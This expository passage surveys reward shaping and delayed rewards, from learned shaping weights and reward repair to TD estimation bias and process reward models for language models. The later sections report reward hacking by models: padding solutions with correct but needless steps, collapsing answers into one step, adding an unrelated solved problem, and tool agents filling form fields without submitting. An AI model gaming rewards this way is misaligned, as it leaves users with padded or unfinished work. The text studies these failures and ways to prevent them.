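Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with a given shaping reward f and learn only how much weight z to give it in each situation:

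r′ = r + z(s,a) f(s,a)

They offer three ways to estimate how the weights affect the policy. The first, which takes the least computation, gives the policy the weights as an extra input. The second differentiates through one policy update, as LIRPG does. The third also accounts for earlier updates, which is more accurate but takes more computation.

The researchers tested the three methods in CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A harmful shaping reward penalised the agent whenever the pole became more upright. In the version with continuous actions, the method that needed the least computation reached about 130 steps and the other two about 180, averaged over 20 runs. Agents that simply added the shaping reward performed poorly throughout. The learned weights on the shaping reward became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward for making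 the pole more upright.

This was an easy case because one negative weight would have been enough for the whole task, and a method with a single weight learned faster. When Hu and colleagues made the shaping reward helpful on one side and harmful on the other, the single weight did worse than separate weights.

LIRPG and the one-update version both judge guidance by its immediate effect. Guidance could improve the next update and still lead to a poor policy in the end. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the policy settle before they update the guidance. At that point, the policy's average update is zero, and it must still be zero after a small change in the guidance. This determines how the settled policy would move:

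change in θ = −H⁻¹A × change in guidance

A measures how the guidance affects the policy's update, and H measures how the policy's own parameters affect it. For a network with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so the method, BARFI, approximates the product without storing H. BARFI also learns a discount factor and penalises high values of it. This addresses the delay by favouring guidance that even a short-sighted agent can learn from.

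In CartPole, they added a reward for copying either a good policy or a bad one. The highest possible score was 500.

| Use of the extra reward | Copying a good policy | Copying a bad policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 498.9 | 9.04 |
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Difference of action-dependent potentials | 8.98 | 500 |

BARFI lost little performance when the advice was good and avoided a collapse when it was bad. The potentials in the last row depended on the action, which the original theorem does not allow, so that result should not count against potential-based shaping in general. With γ below 1, an agent that kept following the good policy received a small negative reward at each step, which discouraged the actions that the good advice recommended.

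None of these methods guarantees the best policy after a finite amount of training. They follow local improvements, and the analysis of BARFI assumes that the policy settles. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also requires that the best policy under the guidance be unique, or that all the best policies have the same true return. In the watch-repair example, guidance of exactly 2 would make repairing and refusing look equally good, although one truly loses 2. The guidance would then have no single true return for the outer level to improve.

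Bahrpeyma describes a variant that avoids differentiating through the policy's learning. A second agent chooses the guidance and learns by trial and error to maximize the first agent's true return. This is simpler to compute, but each agent has to learn while the other keeps changing.

### Constraining the guided policy

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* deals with intrinsic rewards, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) lets the agent maximise its combined reward only among policies that earn as much true reward as possible:

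maximise J_combined(π), subject to J_true(π) = highest possible J_true

If the agent satisfies this constraint exactly, the guidance can affect only the agent's choice among policies that are equally good at the task. In the two-step task, the constraint would require a return of 3, which only a₁ followed by a₄ achieves.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the highest possible return in advance. The paper turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, which gives the objective

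J_combined(π) + m × ( J_true(π) − highest J_true )

The multiplier m rises while the policy falls short. Suppose the true reward favours one policy by 1 and the guidance favours another by 5. The combined reward then favours the wrong policy by 4. Each unit of m adds 1 in favour of the right policy, so m must exceed 4 to reverse the choice. Raising m has the same effect as fading the guidance, except that the agent's measured shortfall determines how quickly it happens.

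The highest true return has to be estimated, for example by training another policy only on the true reward. If that policy has so far reached a return of only 2, a guided policy that takes a₂ and then a₄ appears to satisfy the constraint. Delayed rewards make this failure more likely because they prevented the agent from learning without guidance in the first place.

### Repairing the guidance where it misranks episodes

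Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the guidance itself. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction g:

r̂_new(s,a,s′) = r̂(s,a,s′) + g(s,a,s′)

In each round, the agent trains on the current reward. A person then compares its episodes with those of a reference policy, which need not be good. The method fits the correction g to these preferences but keeps it close to zero on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. On misranked pairs, it keeps g close to zero for the better episode, so g mainly lowers the reward of the worse one. This suits guidance rewards that are too high, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the usual cause of reward hacking. They weaken both restrictions over time in case this assumption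 is wrong.

In the two-step task, the guidance gives 2.25 for a₁ and a₄ but 2.75 for a₂ and a₄. Lowering the reward for a₂ by 0.6 reduces the second total to 2.15, which makes the best policy correct again. The repaired reward gives 0.75 for a₁ and a₃ and 0.65 for a₂ and a₃, although their true returns are 0 and 2. These two totals are now in the wrong order, but this does not affect the best policy. Unlike a residual correction, the repair takes effect at the step where the agent chooses a₂.

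The researchers prove that, for a version with extra exploration, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The proof covers small tasks in which the true return is a weighted sum of known features of the episode. The neural-network version has no such guarantee, but on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks it matched or outperformed methods that learned a reward from scratch, while using substantially fewer preferences.

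These benchmarks assume that nobody can observe the true reward directly. When an agent does receive a delayed return, episodes could be ranked by that return, without a person. However, rankings would discard how much the returns differ, and when returns are random, a lucky episode would sometimes rank above one from a better policy.

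## Why can an agent with a corrected reward still learn the wrong policy?

A residual correction gives every episode its true return, so the best policy under the corrected reward is also the best under the true reward. An agent that estimates its Q-values by temporal-difference (TD) learning may still not learn that policy. The residual depends on the whole episode, but the agent's Q-values usually depend only on the current state and action. This causes an estimation bias, which can lead the agent to the same wrong policy as the uncorrected guidance.

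### Right totals and wrong values

In the example from the section on regression, the agent takes a₁ or a₂ and then a₃ or a₄, and both first actions lead to the same state. The fitted rewards are 0.625 for a₁, 1.125 for a₂, 0.125 for a₃ and 1.625 for a₄. The agent receives the residual together with the reward for its second action.

| Actions | First reward | Second reward, with the residual | Total |
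|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₃ | 0.625 | 0.125 − 0.75 = −0.625 | 0 |
| a₁, a₄ | 0.625 | 1.625 + 0.75 = 2.375 | 3 |
| a₂, a₃ | 1.125 | 0.125 + 0.75 = 0.875 | 2 |
| a₂, a₄ | 1.125 | 1.625 − 0.75 = 0.875 | 2 |

Suppose the data contain all four episodes equally often. Then a₄ earns 2.375 half the time and 0.875 half the time, for an average of 1.625. This equals the fitted reward because the two residuals cancel. Q-learning therefore values a₁ at 0.625 + 1.625 = 2.25 and a₂ at 1.125 + 1.625 = 2.75. The agent takes a₂ and then a₄, for a return of 2 instead of 3.

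An agent that starts with the best policy will still abandon it. If the agent almost always takes a₁ and then a₄, it correctly values a₄ at 2.375 and a₁ at 3. But when it occasionally tries a₂, it adds the same 2.375 to the reward of 1.125 and gets 3.5, so it switches to a₂. Once it takes a₂ regularly, the value of a₄ falls to 0.875, and a₁ and a₂ are worth 1.5 and 2. a₂ always stays ahead by 0.5 because both actions lead to the same state and differ only in their guidance rewards. Without guidance, TD would have valued them equally.

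RUDDER's other correction divides the residual equally among the steps, so the first action receives part of it. With this correction, the reward is 1 for a₁ and 0.75 for a₂ when a₄ follows. TD ranks the first actions correctly if a₄ follows them in more than five-sixths of the stored episodes, but it still ranks a₂ above a₁ if each action appears equally often in the data.

This doesn't contradict the theorem by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, which is about the returns of policies and doesn't cover the values that TD learns. A residual can cause this bias even when the task's own delayed reward depends only on the last state and action, because the residual also depends on the guidance the agent has already received. Potential-based shaping doesn't add this dependence, because its deduction at each step depends only on the two states the agent has moved between.

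### What TD assumes about the state

A state is Markov if the state and the agent's action predict the next reward and next state as well as the full history would. TD relies on this property. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the property fails, one-step TD finds the correct values for a different task, in which each state's rewards and transitions are averages over the histories that led there.

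A T-shaped maze illustrates this problem. The agent sees a blue or red square at the start, walks down a corridor, and must turn up or down at the junction depending on the colour it saw. In the real task, turning up always reaches the goal after one colour and never after the other, but in the averaged task it reaches the goal half the time.

Monte Carlo estimation doesn't need the Markov property because it averages complete returns. The table compares the methods on the example with four episodes.

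| Method | Data | Value of a₁ | Value of a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | All four episodes equally often | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Q-learning | Nearly always a₁, a₄ | 3 | 3.5 |
| Monte Carlo | All four episodes equally often | 1.5 | 2 |
| Monte Carlo | New episodes that all end with a₄ | 3 | 2 |
| Q-learning, with the first action in the state | All four episodes equally often | 3 | 2 |

Monte Carlo also ranks a₂ above a₁ at first, because half of the old episodes with a₁ went on to a₃. But it correctly ranks a₄ above a₃, so the agent starts to take a₄. Once a₄ follows a₁ more than two-thirds of the time, the average return for a₁ overtakes the average for a₂. Recording the first action in the state lets the agent learn the right policy even from the old data, because the agent can then predict the residual.

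*The act of remembering* (2020) also notes that TD may not converge to the true values when an agent has no memory. In its experiments, giving the agent more memory helped, and so did using TD updates that add up the rewards of many steps before relying on an estimate. Updates over 20 steps did far better than updates over 5. With delayed rewards, such an update would have to cover every step from the action to the reward, which brings back much of the noise that TD was meant to avoid.

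Pendrith and McGarity (1998), in *An Analysis of Direct Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Domains*, ask whether an agent that already has the best policy will keep it. They treat the choice in each state as a separate player in a game, so the best policy is an equilibrium if no player appears to gain by changing its choice alone. They prove that, for a general class of non-Markov tasks, the best policy that uses only current observations is always an equilibrium under undiscounted Monte Carlo returns. The guarantee fails with discounting or with TD, as it did above when the agent left a₁ for a₂.

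The agent may not find the best policy, even if that policy is an equilibrium. An agent that always takes a₂ and then a₃ earns 2. Switching only the first action would reduce its reward to 0, and switching only the second would leave it at 2, so the agent may keep this policy even with perfect Monte Carlo estimates.

Allen and colleagues use the gap between the two estimates to test whether the state is Markov. They prove that TD and Monte Carlo values are equal when it is, and almost always differ in a broad class of tasks where it isn't. The example with four episodes is an exception if the agent chooses a₃ and a₄ equally often. Both methods then value a₁ at 1.5 and a₂ at 2, so there is no gap to detect until the agent begins to prefer a₃ or a₄. Allen and colleagues also trained agents with memory to reduce the gap, which often improved performance and never worsened it.

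### Two biases from the delayed reward itself

The same kind of error occurs without guidance. Han and colleagues divide time into intervals and give the agent one reward at the end of each, which may depend on everything the agent did in that interval. They identify two biases in agents that apply ordinary TD to this reward.

They call the first off-policy bias. It is the error from the section on averaging, in which data from several policies distort the value of the last action before a reward. Suppose the delayed reward is the sum of hidden step rewards r, and the last step of the interval is (sₙ,aₙ). TD then learns

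Q(sₙ,aₙ) = r(sₙ,aₙ) + E[ r(s₀,a₀) + … + r(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁), given that the interval ended with (sₙ,aₙ) ]

The second term is the average of what the agent had earned earlier. With K past policies β₁ to β_K, the probability of an earlier history h is

P(h | sₙ,aₙ) = Σₖ βₖ(aₙ|sₙ) Pₖ(h | sₙ) / Σₖ βₖ(aₙ|sₙ)

where Pₖ is the probability under policy βₖ. Each policy's histories count more for the actions that the policy chose more often. (The formula assumes that all the policies reached sₙ equally often. Otherwise, each policy's weight also depends on how often it did.)

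In the earlier example of data from two policies, this term was 0.9 for a₃ and 0.1 for a₄, but the agent still chose correctly. If a₄ had a reward of 0.5 instead of 2, TD would value it at 0.6 and a₃ at 0.9, and the agent would choose a₃, the worse action.

The second, fixed-point bias, remains even when a single policy produced all the data. Han and colleagues demonstrate it with the four-state example from the first section, where the move from A to D earns 1, from A to C 0.01 and from B to D −1, each paid one step later. If half the episodes start in A and the agent then goes to D with probability p, TD learns

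value of D = (p × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / (p + 1) = (p − 1) / (p + 1)

This is 0 when p is 1, −0.33 when p is 0.5, and −1 when p is 0. The value of C is always 0.01. C therefore looks better than D under every policy, including the best one, and D looks worse the less often the agent goes there from A. (Han and colleagues give the value of D as (p − 1)/2, which overlooks that fewer visits to D come from A than from B, but this has the same sign.)

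The agent ends up going from A to C, for an expected return of γ(0.01 − 1)/2 = −0.495γ. It could have earned γ(1 − 1)/2 = 0.

An accurate guidance reward would solve this problem. If the agent received the 1 on leaving A and the −1 on leaving B, no reward would be left to give in D, and TD would learn the right values. Guidance can therefore remove an estimation bias as well as create an objective bias. In the example with a₁ to a₄, though, no set of step rewards matches all four returns, so some residual remains.

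Han and colleagues mention noise as a third problem. The last step in each interval is stored with the reward for the whole interval, and every other step is stored with a reward of zero, so TD updates on small batches of these steps vary a lot.

### A Q-function that remembers the current interval

Han and colleagues' solution leaves the reward alone and changes what the Q-values depend on. Let h be the list of states and actions since the last reward arrived. Their Q-function is

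𝒬(h,s,a) = E[ γ^{k₁} R₁ + γ^{k₂} R₂ + … , given h, s and a ]

where R₁ is the next delayed reward, k₁ is the number of steps until it arrives, and so on. The agent learns 𝒬 by TD, adding each step to h and emptying h whenever a reward arrives.

In the example with four states, the agent now has separate values for D after A (1) and D after B (−1). Going from A to D is worth γ and going from A to C is worth 0.01γ, so one policy update makes the policy optimal.

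Han and colleagues prove that TD with this Q-function has only one fixed point, the correct values of the current policy. This holds for any mixture of past policies in the data, because the expected reward for an interval depends only on the steps in it. The proof assumes that the Q-function is a table with a separate entry for every possible history, and that the data covers every history. With two actions per step and 20 steps per interval, there are more than a million action sequences from a single starting state, so in practice a neural network has to generalise between them.

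The policy itself does not use h. It depends only on the current state and the number of steps since the last reward, which keeps it simple. To justify this, Han and colleagues assume that the delayed reward is past-invariant. If one way of finishing an interval pays more than another after some beginning, it must also pay more after any other beginning of the same length from which both are possible:

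r(x₁,y₁) > r(x₁,y₂) exactly when r(x₂,y₁) > r(x₂,y₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are beginnings and y₁ and y₂ are endings. A sum of step rewards satisfies this, because the beginning adds the same amount whichever ending follows.

They derive a policy-improvement theorem from past-invariance. In each state, the agent picks any possible history and switches to the action with the highest 𝒬 after that history. According to the theorem, the new policy is at least as good as the old one after every history.

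The example with a₁ to a₄ narrowly fails the condition because a₄ beats a₃ after a₁ but ties with it after a₂. If a₂ followed by a₄ returned 2.1 instead of 2, the condition would hold. An agent that started with random choices would value a₁ at 1.5 and a₂ at 2.05, and would prefer a₄ after either, so it would switch to a₂ and a₄. At the next update, it would value a₁ at 3 and a₂ at 2.1, so it would switch to a₁ and have the best policy.

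### When the best policy needs the history

Without past-invariance, a policy that ignores the history can be much worse than one that uses it. Han and colleagues describe a task that starts in one of two states at random, leaves the agent no choice about its first action, and gives a reward of 1 only if the second action has the opposite label to the first. An agent that remembers its first action always gets this reward, and one that doesn't gets 0.5 on average.

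Past-invariance doesn't rule out the problem either. In another of their examples, the first action is 10 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the agent again doesn't choose it. The agent then picks +1 or −1, and the reward is the product of the two numbers. Choosing −1 also leads to a further reward of 5.

| First action | Return for +1 | Return for −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | −5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
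| Average | 5.05 | −0.05 |

The reward for the first interval is past-invariant, because +1 always gives a larger product than −1. Yet the best choice depends on the history, because the later reward of 5 outweighs the loss of 0.2 but not the loss of 20. Ignoring discounting, an agent that uses the history earns 7.45 on average, while one that doesn't can average at most 5.05.

Han and colleagues call this case "bizarre" and say their method may miss the best policy in it. It is also a counterexample to their improvement theorem. Suppose the agent always chooses +1, and its next update happens to use the history with 0.1. The agent switches to −1, and its average return falls from 5.05 to −0.05. The proof assumes that the history never changes the order of the actions' values, which past-invariance alone does not ensure.

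A stronger condition from the same paper repairs the proof. It requires the difference between two endings to be the same after every beginning, not only its sign:

r(x₁,y₁) − r(x₁,y₂) = r(x₂,y₁) − r(x₂,y₂)

The history then raises or lowers the values of all actions equally, so at least one optimal policy ignores it. But this condition is restrictive. If any step can follow any other, it holds only if the delayed reward is a sum of one term per step, where each term may depend on the step's position in the interval. The part of the theory that holds therefore covers roughly the same tasks as regression, although unlike regression it doesn't require data that determine the individual step rewards.

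### Splitting the history from the current step

A network that takes whole histories as input is hard to train. Han and colleagues therefore split the Q-function into two parts:

𝒬(h,s,a) ≈ H(h) + C(s,a)

H accounts for the history and C for the current step. The current action affects only C, so policy updates depend on C alone. In a comparison using the same policy and data batches, these updates varied less than those from a single recurrent network.

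An added penalty keeps H close to the interval's reward once the interval is complete. In the simplest version, H is a sum of one learned term per step, so the penalty is the same least-squares loss that regression methods use to learn guidance rewards. But the agent never receives these terms as rewards, so errors in them can distort its value estimates but not its objective.

The table shows each method's score as a fraction of SAC's score with undelayed rewards, averaged over four simulated robots with six or seven runs each.

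| Steps between rewards | Ordinary SAC | History network without the split | Split, with H as a sum | Split, with H as a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 60 | 0.17 | – | 0.87 | – |

The network without the split is closest to the theory, but it did little better than ordinary SAC. So removing the bias in principle was not enough in these tasks, and having a Q-function that is easy to train mattered more. Ordinary SAC in effect keeps C and drops H, so adding H accounts for most of the gain. H could help by removing bias, reducing noise or both, but the scores do not show which. They show that an agent can cope with long delays without any guidance reward, which fits the method's strong results against IRCR and RUDDER.

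Two other versions used the same kind of term for every step, including the current one, instead of a separate C. Both performed worse than the network without the split. The penalty on H was important on HalfCheetah and Ant but less so on the other two robots, and it was needed more when H was a complex network.

The split can still mislead the agent because it assumes that the current action has the same effect after every history. In the example with a₁ to a₄ and equal data, the best fit of this form predicts the same totals as the regression, so the agent again prefers a₂ to a₁ until it has explored enough. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the split introduces an approximation error but leave its analysis to future work.

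The rewards in the table were all sums of step rewards, for which this assumption is harmless. Han and colleagues also tested a reward based on the highest step reward in each interval, and the split versions again beat both ordinary SAC and the unsplit network. This reward is not quite past-invariant, although they describe it that way. If an interval already contains a step reward of 5, an ending whose highest reward is 4 is no better than one whose highest reward is 3. When outcomes are random, the ranking of two endings can even reverse. An equal chance of 6 or 0 is better than a certain 4 after a 5 (an expected 5.5 against 5) but worse after a 0 (3 against 4). The method can evidently work outside its guarantees, at least on these robots.

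### Other ways to handle the history

If each delayed reward belongs to one known action, the agent can wait for it before learning from that action. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) studies several agents that learn together. Its method stores each observation and action until the matching reward arrives, then updates the Q-values. Q-learning then works as it would without the delay, because it can use old data. But methods that need data from the current policy become biased, because the policy has changed by the time the reward arrives, and this new bias grows with the delay. The method also doesn't apply when one reward covers many actions, as in Han and colleagues' tasks.

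Memory can also hinder learning. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) tests whether agents with memory can forget, using tasks in which every reward arrives a fixed number of steps late. The best policy still needs only the current state, but the delay makes learning harder because the agent has to learn which parts of its memory to ignore.

A designer can instead put the relevant history into the state. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) studies decisions made in fixed-size groups. It proves that if the states have the Markov property, at least one optimal policy uses only the current state, with a separate rule for each position in the group. The designer still has to find such states, which requires knowing what the reward depends on.

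*Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the restriction to simple policies. It lets rewards and transitions depend on the episode's full history so far, and measures agents against the best policy that can use all of that history. By that standard, the agent in the example with 10 and 0.1 should earn 7.45. The number of possible histories still grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so an agent has to learn a summary of the past. If that summary omits something the reward depends on, the bias would return.

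## Do step-by-step rewards bias language models in the same way?

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers is also an agent with a delayed reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action as the next token (a word or part of a word). The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete. In mathematics, it is then typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the state contains all the relevant history, the estimation bias described in the previous section need not arise. Objective bias still can, and the model decides how many steps to write.

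An outcome reward model scores only the complete answer, while a process reward model scores each intermediate step. A step's score may estimate whether the step is correct, or how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. For the best-known dataset for training process reward models, people labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to only 12,000 problems. Cheaper methods have a model finish the solution many times from each step and count the successes, or use another model to check the steps.

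### Why adding up step scores pays for longer answers

Suppose a process reward model gives each correct step 0.9, and a correct final answer earns 1 more. A correct solution in five steps earns 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. A solution that spends ten steps restating the problem and then gives a wrong answer earns 9. Multiplying the step scores by 0.1 reduces the correct solution's total to 1.45, but the padded solution still earns more once it reaches 17 steps. Averaging past returns can produce the same preference for long episodes. A more accurate scorer would not help, because every restatement of the problem is correct.

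*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports this bias in language models trained with a process reward model. The models learned to raise their reward by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, without solving more problems.

### Step inflation and single-step answers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried several rewards that do not simply add up step scores. Their scorer, a 14-billion-parameter model, explains and judges each step of a mathematical solution, then judges the whole solution. They used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller mathematical model, on 17,000 problems.

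The training method was GRPO, which is now the most popular one for reasoning models. It samples several answers to the same problem, here 16, and gives every token of an answer the same advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows the average accuracy on three sets of competition problems and what the model did when nothing prevented it from exploiting the reward.

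| Reward | Accuracy | How the model exploited it |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1% | Added an unrelated, solved problem |
| 60% verdict, 40% share of steps judged correct | Lowest of the four | Wrote more steps |
| 80% verdict, 20% step scores divided by the number of steps | 41.2% | Put everything in one step |
| Verdict, applied only to steps whose own score agrees with it | 44.0% | Wrote more steps |

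With the second reward, the model solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but took 39 steps later, because it split simple additions into several steps. The share of correct steps cannot exceed 1, but adding correct steps raises it when a solution contains mistakes. With two wrong steps, the share is 17/19, or 0.895, in the short solution and 37/39, or 0.949, in the long one.

The reward for the longer solution is only about 0.02 higher, but GRPO magnifies the difference. If all 16 answers receive the same verdict and half contain the extra steps, the longer answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. GRPO would assign the same advantages if half the answers were right and half wrong.

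The third reward had the opposite effect. Each step earns +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the division, since a single correct step earns a full 1. But the step rewards of any fully correct solution add up to 1, regardless of the number of steps. The preference for a single step also depends on the method's normalisation, which subtracts the average reward over all steps in the group.

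Suppose a group contains two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with four. The single step has a reward of 1 and each of the four steps has a reward of 0.25, so the five rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. The single step has an advantage of (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2, while the first step of the longer solution has an advantage of 4 × (0.25 − 0.4)/0.3 = −2. Subtracting a positive mean at every step penalises each step.

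The fourth reward ignores correct steps in solutions with a bad verdict and incorrect steps in solutions with a good one. Without a penalty on the number of steps, the model's solutions kept getting longer. The scorer found few mistakes in very long solutions, so nearly all their steps kept the full advantage of a good verdict.

The step scores themselves added little here. The reward that used only the verdict raised accuracy on six benchmarks to 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for a reward that checked answers against the known solutions. But a scorer trained to give a verdict without first judging the steps did much worse as a reward. Judging the steps seems to have made the verdict more useful, even though the model received no reward for each step.

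### Agents that look busy

The same problem can affect agents that use tools. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for each form field it fills in can learn to keep filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Verma gives this as a general lesson, without measurements. If each filled field earns 0.1 and submitting earns 1, an agent that fills in five fields and submits earns 1.5. An agent that keeps refilling those fields until it has made 20 entries in total earns 2 without submitting.

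Verma reports results for a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair real software. When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, its outputs shrank to about four tokens within 30 training steps. Verma then made several changes, including adding rewards for activity such as running commands and editing files. Training became stable, but after 146 steps only about 5 per cent of attempts passed any test.

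Verma concludes that the activity rewards had taught the model to look busy. But the average reward had fallen from 0.196 to 0.181 since step 16, so the model had not become better at collecting those rewards either. The tasks may have been too hard for it, as Verma also suggests. A search agent in the same book provides clearer evidence. When its reward was a weighted sum, it got better at citing evidence and avoiding unnecessary searches, but its answers became less accurate.

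To fix this, Verma makes the extra rewards depend on success. For the search agent, Verma multiplies them by a gate that is 0 for a completely wrong answer and 0.73 for a perfect one. In the form example, a gate that is 0 unless the agent submits the form reduces the value of the unsubmitted form to 0. But an agent that fills in fields 20 times and then submits still earns 3, twice as much as one that works efficiently. A gate therefore removes the incentive to leave the task unfinished, but the agent still has an incentive to add steps unless the extra rewards themselves favour short solutions.

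A strict gate also gives no reward to an agent that never succeeds, so it provides no guidance when the agent needs it most. Verma therefore recommends always rewarding valid tool calls and safe behaviour, and rewarding progress when a program confirms it, for example by checking that the fields hold the right values. The agent must not be able to earn this progress reward twice for the same field, or it could clear the field and fill it in again, as the simulated bicycle collected its progress reward by riding in circles.

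### Clipping, differencing and the weakest step

Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. Clipping sets a threshold η and pays

min(score − η, 0)

for each step. With η at 0.8, a step with a score of 0.9 earns 0, and a step with a score of 0.3 loses 0.5. Extra correct steps then earn nothing. But since a step can only lose reward, a cautious model may prefer to write fewer of them.

The other fix gives each step a reward equal to its own score minus the next step's score, except the last scored step, which keeps its full score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 become rewards of 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95. The total always equals the first step's score, here 0.9, so repeating a step cannot raise it.

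This limits the bias but does not remove it, since the total still depends on the first step's score. Suppose one opening scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer half the time, while another scores 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 80 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the first has an expected total of 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the second 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so training favours the worse opening. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it subtracts the earlier score instead of the later one and sets the final potential to zero.

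*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURE, a method that values an answer by its weakest step rather than by the sum of its step scores. For a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, the sum is 3 but the minimum is 0.3. Adding more correct steps raises the sum but leaves the minimum unchanged.

To use this with ordinary training algorithms, PURE gives each step a weight that depends on how low its score is:

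new reward = r × exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

Here r is the step's score, and a smaller T puts more weight on the lowest score. When T is 0.1, the weak step in the example gets 0.298 and each of the others gets 0.002, for a total of about 0.304.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, adding up the scores made training collapse almost at once. When they used the minimum score instead, a process reward model trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B about as well as checking the final answers did, in 30 per cent as many training steps. However, the minimum can favour short answers, because every extra reasoning step is another chance of a low score. They saw answers shrink to a single step, or to irrelevant text with no reasoning. Also checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems reduced this behaviour and produced their best model, which had an average accuracy of 53.3 per cent on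 five benchmarks.

### Rewarding progress instead of position

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Rewarding Progress*. They reward a step by how much it changes the chance of success. A separate policy μ, which they call the prover, estimates this chance by finishing the solution from each point. If V(s) is the prover's chance of success from the text s, the Q-value of a step is V after the step, and its advantage is

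A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Suppose the prover succeeds half the time when starting from the unsolved problem. The table compares a correct two-step solution with one that restates the problem five times and then makes a mistake.

| Solution | V after each step | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, two steps | 0.8, 1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Padded and wrong | 0.5 five times, then 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

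Rewarding each step's Q-value gives the padded solution a higher total reward. Each restatement earns 0.5 because it leaves the chance of success at 0.5, even though its advantage is zero.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the advantages of any fixed policy are safe process rewards, while its Q-values may not be. For text, the argument is short. The advantages over a complete answer telescope to V at the end minus V at the start. At the end nothing remains to predict, so V is the true outcome R, and the sum is

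sum of advantages = R − V(start)

The last term depends only on the problem, so the model cannot change it. The Q-values add up to R plus the sum of V after every earlier step, and the model can raise this total by spending more steps where success looks likely. When the next state is partly random, the result for advantages still holds on average. If the advantages are those of μ, a policy's expected sum of advantages is its expected return minus that of μ.

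This also explains why averaging failed in the earlier example, where one route offered a choice between 10 and 0 and the other always returned 8. When one policy produced all the data, the average return for a step is that policy's Q-value. The Q-values added up to 15 on the best route and 16 on the other, which favoured the wrong route. Advantages subtract the policy's average return at each point, which for the random policy is 6.5 at the start. The advantages on the best route are 5 − 6.5 = −1.5 and 10 − 5 = 5, a total of 3.5. On the other route they are 1.5 and 0, a total of 1.5, so the agent chooses correctly.

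The result requires exact advantages. If one network estimates V, and the true outcome replaces its estimate at the end, the errors in its intermediate estimates cancel. If a network predicts each advantage directly, its errors need not cancel and can add up over a long answer. The agent must also maximise the total reward. In the example, the first step of the best route has a negative advantage, so an agent that maximised only the immediate reward would avoid it.

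A safe advantage can still be uninformative. A prover strong enough to recover from any mistake gives nearly every step an advantage of zero, and so does one that always fails. Setlur and colleagues therefore look for provers that sometimes succeed and that distinguish between the steps the model is likely to take. They add the prover's advantages to the outcome reward, and report that this made reinforcement learning five to six times as sample-efficient as training with an outcome reward model, with accuracy more than 6 per cent higher.

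Jia and colleagues also question how much step-by-step supervision is needed in principle. They prove that if the data cover the relevant behaviour, learning from outcomes alone needs more data than learning from step-by-step supervision by at most a factor that is polynomial in the answer's length. That factor can still be very large for answers with thousands of tokens.

### Potential-based rewards for the turns of a conversation

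*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* shows how a potential can measure progress in a conversation. In one of its scenarios, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a presentation. If she can attend, he should review her slides, and if she cannot, he should present in her place. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, such as whether Maya can attend, so no plan is right in both.

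After every turn, the agent is asked, outside the conversation, which plan it would record if the conversation ended there. A program checks the plan against the facts and adds 0.25 to the potential if it fits. Once the private fact is available in both conversations, the program adds another 0.10 if the agent's plan fits and the plan from the other version would not.

Suppose Maya cannot attend, but Leo at first plans to review her slides. The potential starts at 0. When he learns that she cannot attend and changes his plan, the potential rises to 0.35, and that turn receives a reward of 0.35. If the conversation then succeeds completely, the final reward is 1 and the last turn receives the remaining 0.65. If the final reward is only 0.2, the last turn receives −0.15.

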